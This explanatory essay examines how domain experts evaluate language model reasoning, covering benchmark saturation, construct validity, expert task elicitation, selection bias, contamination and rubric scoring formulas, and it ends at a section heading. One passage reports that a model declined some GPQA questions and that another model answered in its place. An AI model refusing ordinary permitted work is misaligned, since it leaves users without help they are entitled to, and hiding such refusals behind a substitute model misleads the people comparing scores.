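# Domain Experts as Evaluators of Language Model Reasoning in Specialised Fields

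## What general reasoning tests measure and what specialised fields require

People now use large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce text, for work that once needed a trained specialist, such as suggesting a diagnosis, drafting a contract, deriving a formula or repairing software. Developers and outside testers compare models mostly by using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A general reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with short checkable answers, intended to measure reasoning across subjects. In expert evaluation, domain experts read what a model produced and decide whether it would pass as competent work in their field. Domain experts are people who have trained and now practise in a field, and whose judgement on the matter in hand its members would accept. A model may score near the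 top of a general benchmark and still leave out a step that a clinician or a software maintainer considers mandatory. The evidence is mixed on how often this happens and how much of it results from the way people build the tests.

### One question, one key, one percentage

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a test made up of multiple-choice science questions, and most testers use a subset of 198 called "Diamond". Vals AI, an independent testing company, says on its *GPQA Diamond* results page that the subset contains questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. One question describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. A physicist would reason that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and that the uncertainty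 is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter lifetime, this is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger.

The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and to end with "The correct answer is" and a letter. A short program then searches the output for that letter. The physics is in the text before the letter, and nothing in the scoring touches it. The final figure is an average:

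score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

where pᵢ is 1 if attempt i matches the key and 0 if it does not.

On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o has 50.25% on the same list. The highest score on the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, was 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. The test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point, and the ten best models on the Vals AI list are now within five questions of each other. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to separate them. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models for this reason.

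Artificial Analysis also reports human accuracy of 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. These figures probably describe GPQA's larger pool of questions, because the Diamond set keeps only questions that the validating experts answered correctly. The thirty-point gap between models' Diamond scores and the expert figure therefore doesn't show that models outperform physicists by that much.

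In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium present Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a response to saturation, because models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older multi-subject exam. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, according to Epoch AI, and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Scale AI notes that about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The rest require a short answer, which a second language model compares with the reference answer.

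Humanity's Last Exam is much harder than GPQA. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, the best result in August 2026 was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 questions that need no image. A model's score also depends on which tools it is allowed to use. Notes on Anthropic's own 2026 testing, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* listed the original exam as a legacy test, and the company had moved to HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge.

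### What short answers buy, and what they lose

Testers have sensible reasons for working this way. The tests are inexpensive to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used about 7,700 tokens (word fragments) per GPQA question at a list price of $12 per million, so running all 198 questions costs roughly $20, less than most specialists charge for an hour. The results are also repeatable. When Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on models whose developers had published their own scores, its results were mostly close to theirs. And because every model answers the same questions, the scores can be compared. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts and settings and combines nine tests into one weighted index, though its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". Comparisons do need some care. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for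 Agents with Tools* criticises other lists for mixing results on the full exam with results on the text-only part.

Multiple-choice tests score only the chosen answer, not the reasoning behind it. A wrong derivation that ends in the right letter gets the same mark as a sound one, and a blind guess among four options is correct a quarter of the time on average.

An average over single attempts also doesn't show how dependable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on groups of four closely related, easy prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole group. The lower figure is more useful to someone who prescribes medication or files documents every day, although the drop may be smaller for purely written work, since most of the remaining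 errors were in reading images.

Benchmark scores can also obscure refusals. Claude Fable 5 has 93.18% on Vals AI's GPQA list, but in that run an older model answered whenever Fable 5 declined a question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score falls to about 55% if those refusals count as failures. Both figures are accurate, but only the second measures Fable 5 without the older model's help.

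A short answer key requires a settled answer, which questions at the edge of a field may not have. FutureHouse, a research organisation that works on AI for science, compared the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with the published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. Such errors make models look worse than they are and account for some of the apparent gap between models and experts. On *HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition of the exam, seven leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or the key had been wrong.

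### Leaving expertise out on purpose

A general reasoning test can be well designed and still measure little that matters in medicine or law. Liu, An and colleagues (2026) designed the problems in *GENERAL365* to require only school-level knowledge. Whereas a clinician might want a test to include more specialist knowledge, they object that GPQA and HLE mix reasoning with recall, so a high score may come from having absorbed the specialist literature. They wrote 365 original problems and 1,095 variants. In one, five strangers line up by age, fifteen clues fix their clothes, shoes and home regions, and the solver has to multiply together every age that one of them could have, which gives 420. Software checks the numerical answers, and GPT-4.1 grades the others. The team reviewed 1,460 gradings by hand and found that the combined method was right 99.6% of the time.

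The best of 26 models, Gemini-3-Pro, reached 62.8% in April 2026. Liu and colleagues conclude that current models reason much better inside familiar domains than outside them. This may be true, but the models they tested are now several releases old. They also removed the problems that top models solved easily, which lowers every score, so the 62.8% is a poor guide to what share of everyday reasoning a model can manage.

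In one of this test's eight categories, the rules contradict common sense, so good reasoning means setting aside knowledge of the world and sticking to the premises. A medical consultation mostly doesn't work like such a puzzle, because a competent doctor considers things that nobody put in the question.

### What a field adds: an invented case

Suppose a woman of 82, weighing 50 kg, has a clot in her leg, and a doctor asks a model for the dose of a blood thinner. The usual dose is 1 mg per kilogram twice a day. The kidneys remove the drug, so patients whose kidneys clear less than 30 ml of blood plasma a minute get it only once a day. The model multiplies the usual dose by her weight and answers "50 mg twice a day" without considering her kidney function. Its answer matches the key, so it gets full marks.

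The answer happens to be right. A common bedside estimate of clearance for a woman is 0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), where creatinine is a waste product in the blood, measured in milligrams per decilitre. Her creatinine is 0.9, which gives a clearance of about 38. With a creatinine of 1.2, the clearance would be about 29, and the same answer would be twice the correct daily dose.

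The model left out part of the procedural logic, which consists of the steps a field requires, their order, and the conditions for stopping, going back or choosing another route. Here the doctor determines clearance before choosing a dose, uses a different schedule if clearance is under 30, and waits for a blood test if there is no recent one.

A doctor who works with old people would know things that are in neither the question nor the formula. A creatinine of 0.9 looks normal, but muscle produces creatinine and a frail patient has little muscle, so a patient with this result can still have rather poor kidney function. The doctor may also know that this ward tends to start people on painkillers that strain the kidneys, which would make last week's result out of date. This is contextual knowledge, meaning what practitioners know about circumstances, exceptions, history and local rules, and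 much of it is unwritten.

Before releasing the drug, the hospital pharmacist also wants a dated blood result and a worked clearance calculation on the chart, and sends back a bare "50 mg" even if the dose is correct. Every field has a validation standard like this, which a result must meet before practitioners accept it. Mathematicians require a proof, laboratory scientists a control experiment, lawyers a cited authority, and software engineers a code review.

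Short-answer questions can test procedure if skipping a step changes the answer. If the question gave a creatinine of 1.2, a model that skipped the kidney check would get it wrong, and no expert would need to read its reasoning. Such questions fail when the shortcut and the proper method give the same answer, and it takes someone who knows the field to identify those cases. Changing the creatinine also doesn't meet the pharmacist's demand, because the numerical answer can't show whether the check was documented. Nor does it show whether the model ignored the kidneys or considered them without writing it down.

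### Construct validity

Construct validity, a concept psychologists used long before language models existed, is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. Under this definition, validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so a GPQA score can be good evidence about a model's ability to answer graduate science questions but weak evidence about its ability to run a laboratory.

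To study how researchers design and interpret language model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read the 522, kept 445, and recorded how each benchmark's makers had defined the ability being tested, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and interpreted the results.

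Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and even a suggestion by the makers that their design better captured what users want could count. In 81.3% of cases, at least part of the scoring was exact matching against a key, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These matter when scores are close, as they are on GPQA Diamond. If one treats its 198 questions as a sample, a score of 95% has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), about 1.5 percentage points, while the ten leading models on the Vals AI list span 2.3 points. Comparing the models question by question would be somewhat more precise, but the order of the top models is mostly noise.

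The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they are testing and state what they leave out, keep side skills such as output formatting from affecting the score, and sample tasks that represent the whole range. They should also disclose what they reuse from older tests, check whether the questions have leaked into training data, report uncertainty, study the errors models make, and justify the link between the test and its real-world use. Bean and colleagues apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They find it generally valid as a test of school arithmetic but doubt claims that extend the result to "logical reasoning".

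In the review, two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers with moderate agreement (0.524 after correction for chance), so the percentages are less precise than they appear. The search was also limited to conferences and years that exclude GPQA and HLE. It did not cover specialised medical or legal venues, where one would expect to find more tests by practitioners.

General ability is not in doubt, since models proved major theorems in 2026 and a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. It is less clear what a general score implies about a particular field. GPT-6 Astra, at its "Max" setting, has 96.1% on GPQA Diamond and, in late-2026 results from Artificial Analysis, 8.6% on a test of legal work. Few tests are as strict as the legal one, which gives credit for a task only if the work meets every criterion and contains no material fabrication, so the low score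 should not be read as a collapse in reasoning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) offers a plainer comparison, having tried six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of its general capability index.

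## Turning a field's working practice into test tasks

Epoch AI could test models on its own work because the people setting the tasks also knew the job. Most people who build benchmarks don't practise medicine or law, so they have to learn the procedure from people who do. Experienced practitioners leave out much of what they do when they describe their work, so simply asking them works less well than one might expect.

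### How much experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis uses interviews and observation to find out what skilled people notice, decide and check as they work. Researchers have used it to measure how much experts leave out when they describe a task unaided, by comparing their descriptions with a fuller list compiled from structured interviews. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors, having asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then reviewed the recordings with the surgeons and asked about their decisions. The team used the interviews to draw up one checklist of 26 steps and another of 14 decision points, and scored the teaching against both.

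The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps, and the other two mentioned 46% and 50%. They explained how to do only 50%, 30% and 26% of the steps, respectively. For decision points, such as how hard one can push the instrument without causing harm, the figures were 43%, 25% and 38%. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice, which makes a skill automatic, so that its steps run together and the expert no longer has conscious access to them.

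*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a later study of an emergency procedure for opening the airway through the neck, gave similar results. Three experts teaching the procedure left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. Structured questioning raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%. A third were still missing, so one interview is probably too few. Even so, the method of questioning seems to matter more than the number of experts. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, a structured interview with one trauma surgeon produced a more accurate and complete description than unaided accounts from several.

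The samples are tiny, and the colonoscopy study had a single analyst and took its checklists from the same three surgeons. All three studies also concern surgery, which depends heavily on manual skill. Lawyers, who write down reasons for a living, may omit less, so the 73% isn't a reliable estimate for contract drafting. However, the surgeons described their decisions about as badly as their hand movements, and decisions are the part of their work most like a lawyer's.

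### Interviewing from a finished case

*The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) describes an interview that begins with a difficult incident from the expert's past. The interviewer spends up to two hours on it, asking what the expert noticed, how they interpreted it and what they did. Interviewing this way takes skill, so Militello and her colleagues developed a simpler set of methods for the US Navy. The expert first divides the task into three to six steps and marks those that need hard thinking. The interviewer then asks short questions to draw out examples of anomalies, improvisation and tricks of the trade. Finally, the expert works through a simulated incident and says, for each decision, which cues mattered and where someone less experienced would go wrong.

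Militello tested the simpler methods with 23 graduate students who were new to them. After a six-hour workshop, the students interviewed firefighters and naval technicians. Raters, including practitioners, judged the material they obtained to be relevant and accurate. A benchmark builder could presumably learn to do the same.

The questions for writing test tasks can go in the order below. The employment lawyer is invented, as is her client, a dismissed worker who wants to know whether she can still sue.

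1. **Start from a finished case.** The lawyer opens the closed file and goes through what arrived, when, and what she did with it. The emails and drafts remind her of things that a general question would not.
2. **Ask for the order of the steps.** She establishes the last day of employment, finds the deadline that applied on that date, checks whether anything extended it, and only then considers whether the claim is any good.
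3. **Ask what would make her stop.** If the deadline is a few days away, she files a bare claim first and does the analysis afterwards.
4. **Ask what a reviewer would demand.** The partner who signs the advice wants the article of the statute, the version in force at the time, and the count of days.
5. **Ask what a newcomer gets wrong.** Trainees count from the date of the dismissal letter. If the worker then served two months' notice, they may tell a client with a good claim that she is too late.

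The last answer is often the most useful because it shows what the task must contain. If the file did not include a notice period, the trainee's mistake would go undetected.

Surgeons who design assessments ask much the same questions. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* includes prompts about errors the experts have seen, the most critical step, and common reasons for having to intervene again. It recommends using more than 15 experts and allowing three to six months in typical cases. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, interviews with nine experts about heart bypass operations produced 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls, each of which could become a test item. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing each hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work.

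The test builder turns the finished case into a task by hiding its ending. *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* describes three stages for making such scenarios: extracting the judgement from experts, producing the scenario, and testing it. People tend to skip the testing, but if other practitioners can't reach a defensible answer from the material given, the task is probably missing something the lawyer had in her file.

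### From practice to specification

The largest attempt to write working practice down as tasks is probably *DOLOMITES*, published by Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues in January 2025. They recruited 266 people from 25 fields through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and required formal education in the field and at least three years of work. Each person described two writing tasks from their job. The tasks had to be purely textual, need expertise, come up at least every few months, and take between about half an hour and a few days. After manual filtering, 519 tasks remained, including drafting a petition to challenge a decision, planning a toxicity test and listing possible radiotherapy regimens for a cancer patient.

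Every description follows one template, shown below for the lawyer's case. The right-hand column applies to a test of whether the model knows the procedure.

| Part of the template | In the invented case | Show it to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Advise whether the worker can still sue | Yes |
| Input | Contract, dismissal letter, emails, date of the first meeting | Yes |
| Output | A letter of advice with the deadline and its legal basis | Yes |
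| Procedure | Last day, deadline in force, extensions, merits | No |
| Notes and common mistakes | Counting from the date of the letter | No |

Malaviya and colleagues gave models the whole task description, including the procedure. This is sensible if the aim is to measure how useful a model would be to an expert who supplies instructions, but it doesn't test whether the model would check the deadline before the merits without being told to.

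Three other experts from the field rated each task, and judged about 76% of the tasks likely to be part of regular practice. These ratings support the choice of tasks more than they support the procedures. The experts who wrote the procedures filled in a form as if teaching a novice. Sullivan's surgeons were also teaching novices when they left out at least half of the how-to steps, so the 519 procedures probably have gaps too, though perhaps smaller ones, since writing leaves time to think.

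A model drafted each of the 1,857 concrete examples from web documents, and the expert who had contributed the task corrected the draft. In a sample of 100, the experts had added facts to 88 and changed facts in 65. Starting from a draft saves expensive expert time, but the examples may then contain difficulties generated by a model rather than those found in real files.

*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) relies more on real documents. It has 11 tasks in nine domains and 1,050 samples, each with a human-written reference answer. In one task, the model summarises a legal case from an average of about 114,000 tokens of court documents. Summarising a complex case takes a proficient lawyer more than ten hours. For every task, experts either designed or validated a list of what the output must contain. The list for case summaries has 26 items, including the cause of action and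 the remedy sought, and also took more than ten hours to write.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of 11 models tested in 2025, scored 26.8% on a measure that penalises both missing and unsupported content. The models filled in over 67% of the required items, but often incorrectly, so checking only whether every heading was present would have greatly overrated them. These models are several generations old, so the score is weak evidence about current ones.

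Ruan and colleagues included a task only if they could write a well-defined rubric for it. This makes the scoring more consistent but also favours work that can be graded with a checklist. Tasks that call for advice based on a particular judge's habits or a hospital ward's routines are less likely to be included.

### Rules that expire

Suppose the legislature doubles the lawyer's deadline from three months to six on 1 January. Two workers with otherwise identical files, one dismissed in December and one in January, now need different advice. A model that learned the old rule will get the January case wrong, and a model that knows only the new rule will get the December case wrong. If all the test cases date from after the change, the test won't detect the December error.

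Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CLAW*, tested whether language models know Chinese statutes in the detail that courts use to cite them. They collected all 306 national statutes in 424 dated versions and divided them into 64,849 entries, down to the subparagraph. Each question names a statute and its date, and the model has to recite a provision or identify where a given text appears. The best of ten models, Doubao-1.5-Pro, identified the right article 58.8% of the time. On average, paragraph-level accuracy was about a third of article-level accuracy. Models, even the strong DeepSeek-R1, repeatedly supplied text from the wrong version of a law, often an outdated one.

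Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection that practising lawyers can look up statutes instead of reciting them, and ran preliminary trials with online search. Models still retrieved provisions poorly, partly because several versions of the same statute circulate on the web. Search tools have improved since early 2025, but a model that searches still has to identify which date matters.

The benchmark also tests reasoning on 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court published as guidance for other courts. Models that recalled statutes better tended to reason better about the cases, with a correlation of 0.70 at the paragraph level, though Doubao, the best at finding articles, came seventh in reasoning. With only ten models, the true correlation could be anything from weak to very strong.

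A lawyer's answer key can become wrong when the law changes, and a model that gives the new rule then loses the mark. Each task should therefore state the date at which its facts are set, and the test builder should record when an expert last confirmed the key.

### Fifty problems in condensed matter theory

Condensed matter theory is the branch of physics that explains how large numbers of interacting particles produce phenomena such as superconductivity. Few people can write research-level questions about it, so Pan, Berg and colleagues (2025) assembled an international panel of professors and postdoctoral researchers for *CMT-BENCHMARK*. Each contributed original problems that they would expect a strong graduate student or member of their own group to answer correctly. The 50 problems cover seven methods, several of which simulate quantum systems on a computer, and a category for model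 building and basic principles. Contributors supplied a written explanation with each solution, and another panel member checked both before the problem was included.

The scoring is automatic and gives no partial credit. The model puts its final answer in a box, and software compares it with the author's. For ordinary algebra, the software can substitute numbers into both expressions and see whether they agree. That fails for the operators of quantum mechanics, where the order of multiplication matters. If c† adds a fermion (a particle such as an electron) to a given state and c removes one, then

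c c† = 1 − c† c

so two physicists can write the same correct answer in forms that look different. The software applies rules like this one to put both answers into a standard order and then compares them. Most multiple-choice problems have more than five options, to make lucky guesses rare.

In October 2025, GPT-5 solved 30% of the 50 problems, o3 26% and GPT-5 mini 24%. The mean over 17 models was 11.4%, and 18 problems went unsolved. A score of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the order of the top three is weak evidence of which model is better.

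Some wrong answers violated basic symmetries. One problem concerned the Ising model, a lattice of small magnets that each point up or down. Normally, flipping every magnet leaves the energy unchanged, and the system can break this symmetry by settling into a mostly-up or mostly-down state. In this problem, an outside field already favoured one direction, so there was no symmetry to break. Some models still predicted a symmetry-breaking transition, apparently because the textbook version has one. In another case, models attributed a simulation's inefficiency to the "sign problem", a well-known obstacle in quantum simulations. Some found the real bottleneck only after the prompt ruled out the sign problem.

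A physicist would catch such errors at once and would want to know where the reasoning went wrong. The benchmark's score can't show this, because Pan and colleagues deliberately discard the reasoning and grade only the boxed answer. Their diagnoses of the errors come from experts who looked at what models did while the panel was developing the problems.

Scores rose quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page gives 50.5% for that model in February 2026, 41.0% for GPT-5.2, 39.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* states that Google computed them itself, used Gemini to judge correctness, and reported "pass@8". That label usually means success in at least one of eight attempts, but every score on 50 problems would then be a multiple of 2%. None of the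 four is, so Google more likely averaged eight runs.

After Pan and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, many of its problems turned out to be faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit published in September, condensed matter theorists checked every problem statement for completeness and consistency, then checked its solution. They found errors in 30 of the 50 problems, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on the corrected set, so about two-thirds of its apparent shortfall came from errors in the test.

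The audit doesn't show that a model can do a physicist's work. Sous, one of the auditors, writes in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that models working on a research project still drift, forget what they have established and struggle to find the next meaningful step. He considers choosing which calculation to do the hardest part of physics. Whoever writes a problem with one boxed answer has mostly made that choice already. To test whether a model can make it, an evaluator would have to go back to a finished project and ask the model what to do next.

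### Keeping only what models fail

CMT-Benchmark's scores are low partly because of faulty problems and partly because the panel developed its problems by testing them on models until the models failed. Panel members wrote the problems in a shared spreadsheet that could send them to GPT-4o and three versions of Gemini (2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro). They saw the answers, made their problems harder, and tried again. A problem went forward to review once all four models had failed it.

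Keeping or dropping tasks according to how models performed on them distorts the scores, a problem called a selection effect. Suppose a panel of experts writes 200 candidate questions and model A solves 100 of them. The panel publishes only the 100 that A failed. Model A now scores 0%, although it can answer half of what the experts thought worth asking. Model B is equally able, but its failures are independent of A's, so it has an even chance on each remaining question and scores about 50%. A reader of the leaderboard would conclude that B is far better.

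Real models share training data and therefore share some failures. If both models solve a fraction p of the candidates, and φ is the correlation between their successes, then B's expected score on A's failures is

p × (1 − φ)

With p = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, B scores 30%. The published figure therefore depends on how much B resembles A, a similarity unrelated to how good either is at physics.

The filtering models don't score exactly zero, because a model can fail a question once and solve it on another attempt. The four models in the spreadsheet scored between 2% and 14% on the final benchmark and averaged 7.5%, while the other 13 averaged 12.6%. The filtering models scored lower, as expected, but the comparison is rough because the other 13 include stronger models such as GPT-5.

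Filtering also raises the proportion of faulty questions. Suppose 20 of 200 candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and a model solves half of the other 180 but "fails" all 20. The panel keeps 90 sound questions and 20 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 10% to 18%. If the model solves 90% of the sound questions, only 18 of them remain alongside the 20 faulty ones, and more than half of the benchmark is faulty. This may have contributed to the 30 faulty problems, although the reviewer who checked each one should have caught many of them. The same problem affects later reviews of a strong model's failures. When the auditors examined 98 rejected answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and only eight to the model.

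It is still reasonable to look for questions that models fail, and doing so delays saturation. Pan and colleagues say the back-and-forth also helped authors remove ambiguities and taught the panel which kinds of mistake to look for. But a test built this way can show only that a weakness exists, not how often a practitioner would meet it.

### Sampling, reporting and holding back

The best protection is to choose the tasks before anyone sees a model's output. The employment lawyer's firm could take every tenth file it closed last year, including the easy ones. Xu and colleagues similarly took all 256 guiding cases published up to 8 April 2025 and removed only two, which were no longer in effect. A builder who wants harder tasks can select them by what makes the work hard for practitioners, since a question that GPT-4o happened to fail may not be hard for a lawyer. For their legal summaries,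 Ruan and colleagues asked legal researchers what makes a case hard, then selected cases by document length and the numbers of appeals, complaints and dockets.

Builders who filter on model failures should report how many tasks they discarded and why, and should report results separately for models that took no part in the filtering. In the example of the 200 questions, reporting that model A solved the 100 discarded questions would let readers recover its true rate of 50%. Separate results for other models reduce the distortion but don't remove it, because a new model is likely to share some failures with an older one from the same developer.

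Even a fair sample can be contaminated if test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. CMT-Benchmark's problems are public, as are the Chinese court's guiding cases and the judges' reasoning. Malaviya and colleagues checked for contamination by searching two large public text collections for the eight-word sequences in 100 of their examples. They counted an example as contaminated if at least 70% of its sequences appeared, and no example met that threshold. The check would miss paraphrases and translations, and developers of commercial models may train on much text outside those two collections.

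Keeping part of the test private is safer, as Ruan and colleagues do with the data for four of their 11 tasks. But outsiders can't correct private questions. The physicists who found 30 faulty problems in CMT-Benchmark, for example, needed access to all 50.

A builder can get most of both benefits by splitting one sample at random, publishing half and keeping the other half private. Auditors can check the public half, and the error rate they find is a fair estimate of the private half's. Comparing a model's scores on the two halves also tests for contamination. If a model gets 80 of 100 public questions right and 60 of 100 private ones, the difference of 20 points is about three times its standard error of 6.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the private half eventually stops being reliable, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to its developer's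 servers.

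## Writing a rubric and computing a score

Experts write rubrics to score open-ended responses, such as a letter of advice, which can be right in one paragraph and harmful in the next and so can't be marked with an answer key like a multiple-choice question. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted. A grader, more often a language model than a person, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula turns these decisions into a score.

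### Scoring advice on a home sale

*DAYJOB* (2026) is Surge AI's account of its own benchmark, and the company sells training data and expert labour to AI developers. In a tax case from the benchmark, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly told her that she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on either date, but didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. In five attempts, OpenAI's Astra never identified this deadline, while Claude Opus identified it every time.

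The IRS, the US tax authority, gives the rule in *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home*. A seller can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from her income, or $500,000 on a joint return, if she owned the home and lived in it for at least 24 months of the five years before the sale. If Anna sells at the end of August 2027, the five years begin at the end of August 2022, and she lived in the condo for exactly two of them. If she sells a month later, she is a month short. At a 15% tax rate, losing the exclusion could cost her up to $37,500.

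To write the rubric, a tax adviser might first draft the letter she would send, then turn each statement Anna needs into a yes-or-no criterion. The adviser gives more points to the statements that matter more, and negative points to anything that would do harm. The points below and the three answers are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms that both proposed dates qualify | +4 | Yes | Yes | No |
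| States the exclusion limit | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the date when eligibility ends | +8 | No | No | No |
| Tells the client that delay has no cost | −6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Points earned | | 6 | 0 | −4 |

The maximum score is 14, the sum of the positive points. Answer A scores 6/14, or 43%, although it meets two of the three positive criteria. Answer B adds one reassuring sentence and scores 0. Answer C scores −4/14, or −29%.

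An answer that gave only the deadline would score 8/14, or 57%, which is higher than answer A's score, even though it wouldn't address Anna's question. The adviser could defend this by arguing that Anna knows to ask about her two dates but not about the deadline, though another adviser might find the result absurd.

A grader who doesn't know tax law can't tell whether an answer that names August 2029 meets the criterion "gives the date when eligibility ends", so the criterion should include the correct date. The rubric guide for *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, recommends that each criterion test one thing and require an action rather than an acknowledgement. By that standard, "advises Anna to close before the end of August 2027" is better than "mentions that timing matters".

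### The HealthBench formula

The calculation comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that it has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Negative criteria, which describe content to avoid, made up 30% of the criteria (12,218 of 41,180) in a sample of 3,474 responses that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded with HealthBench rubrics. The strongest model at HealthBench's publication, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.60 overall and 0.32 on a subset of 1,000 hard conversations.

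The score for one conversation is

s = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) / (sum of the positive w)

where wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and zᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. To "meet" a negative criterion is to do the harmful thing. The benchmark score is the mean of s over all conversations, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out from the official protocol.

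Descriptions of the clipping rule differ on whether to clip each response's score or only the mean. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each response's score before averaging, which removes the negative scores of the worst answers. If a benchmark had three conversations, with the scores of answers A, B and C, the mean would be 4.8%, but raising answer C from −29% to 0 first would make it 14.3%. Clipping only the mean is probably the correct reading, since benchmarks that borrowed the formula do the same, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes that rule for HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' questions.

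The score also depends on whether a criterion is phrased as a reward or a penalty. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some HealthBench criteria for responding to a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response gets 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and improve posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting. It loses 5 for not advising the person to seek help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. On these three criteria alone, a response with both tips but no advice to seek help scores 10/15, or 67%. If the physician had instead awarded 5 points for including that advice, the same response would score 15/20, or 75%.

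One remedy is to subtract the lowest possible total from both the points earned and the maximum. The neck response then scores (10 + 5)/(15 + 5), or 75%, whichever way the physician phrased the criterion. But this method also gives an empty response credit for avoiding errors. In Anna's case the lowest total is −6, so a blank page would score 6/20, or 30%, because it doesn't tell her that delay is free.

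Under either version, points earned on some criteria can make up for failures on others, so Answer A gets 43% for advice that a tax firm might refuse to send. Some benchmarks limit this. Surge AI counts an attempt as a success only if it meets at least 95% of a task's criteria, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 led its tax benchmark in October 2026 with a pass rate of 10.8%. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a response's score to zero if it contains any safety-critical error. Scores produced by these different rules can't be compared directly, because a model that met 90% of the criteria on every task would score highly under HealthBench's formula but get zero under Surge AI's.

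### PRBench: law and finance

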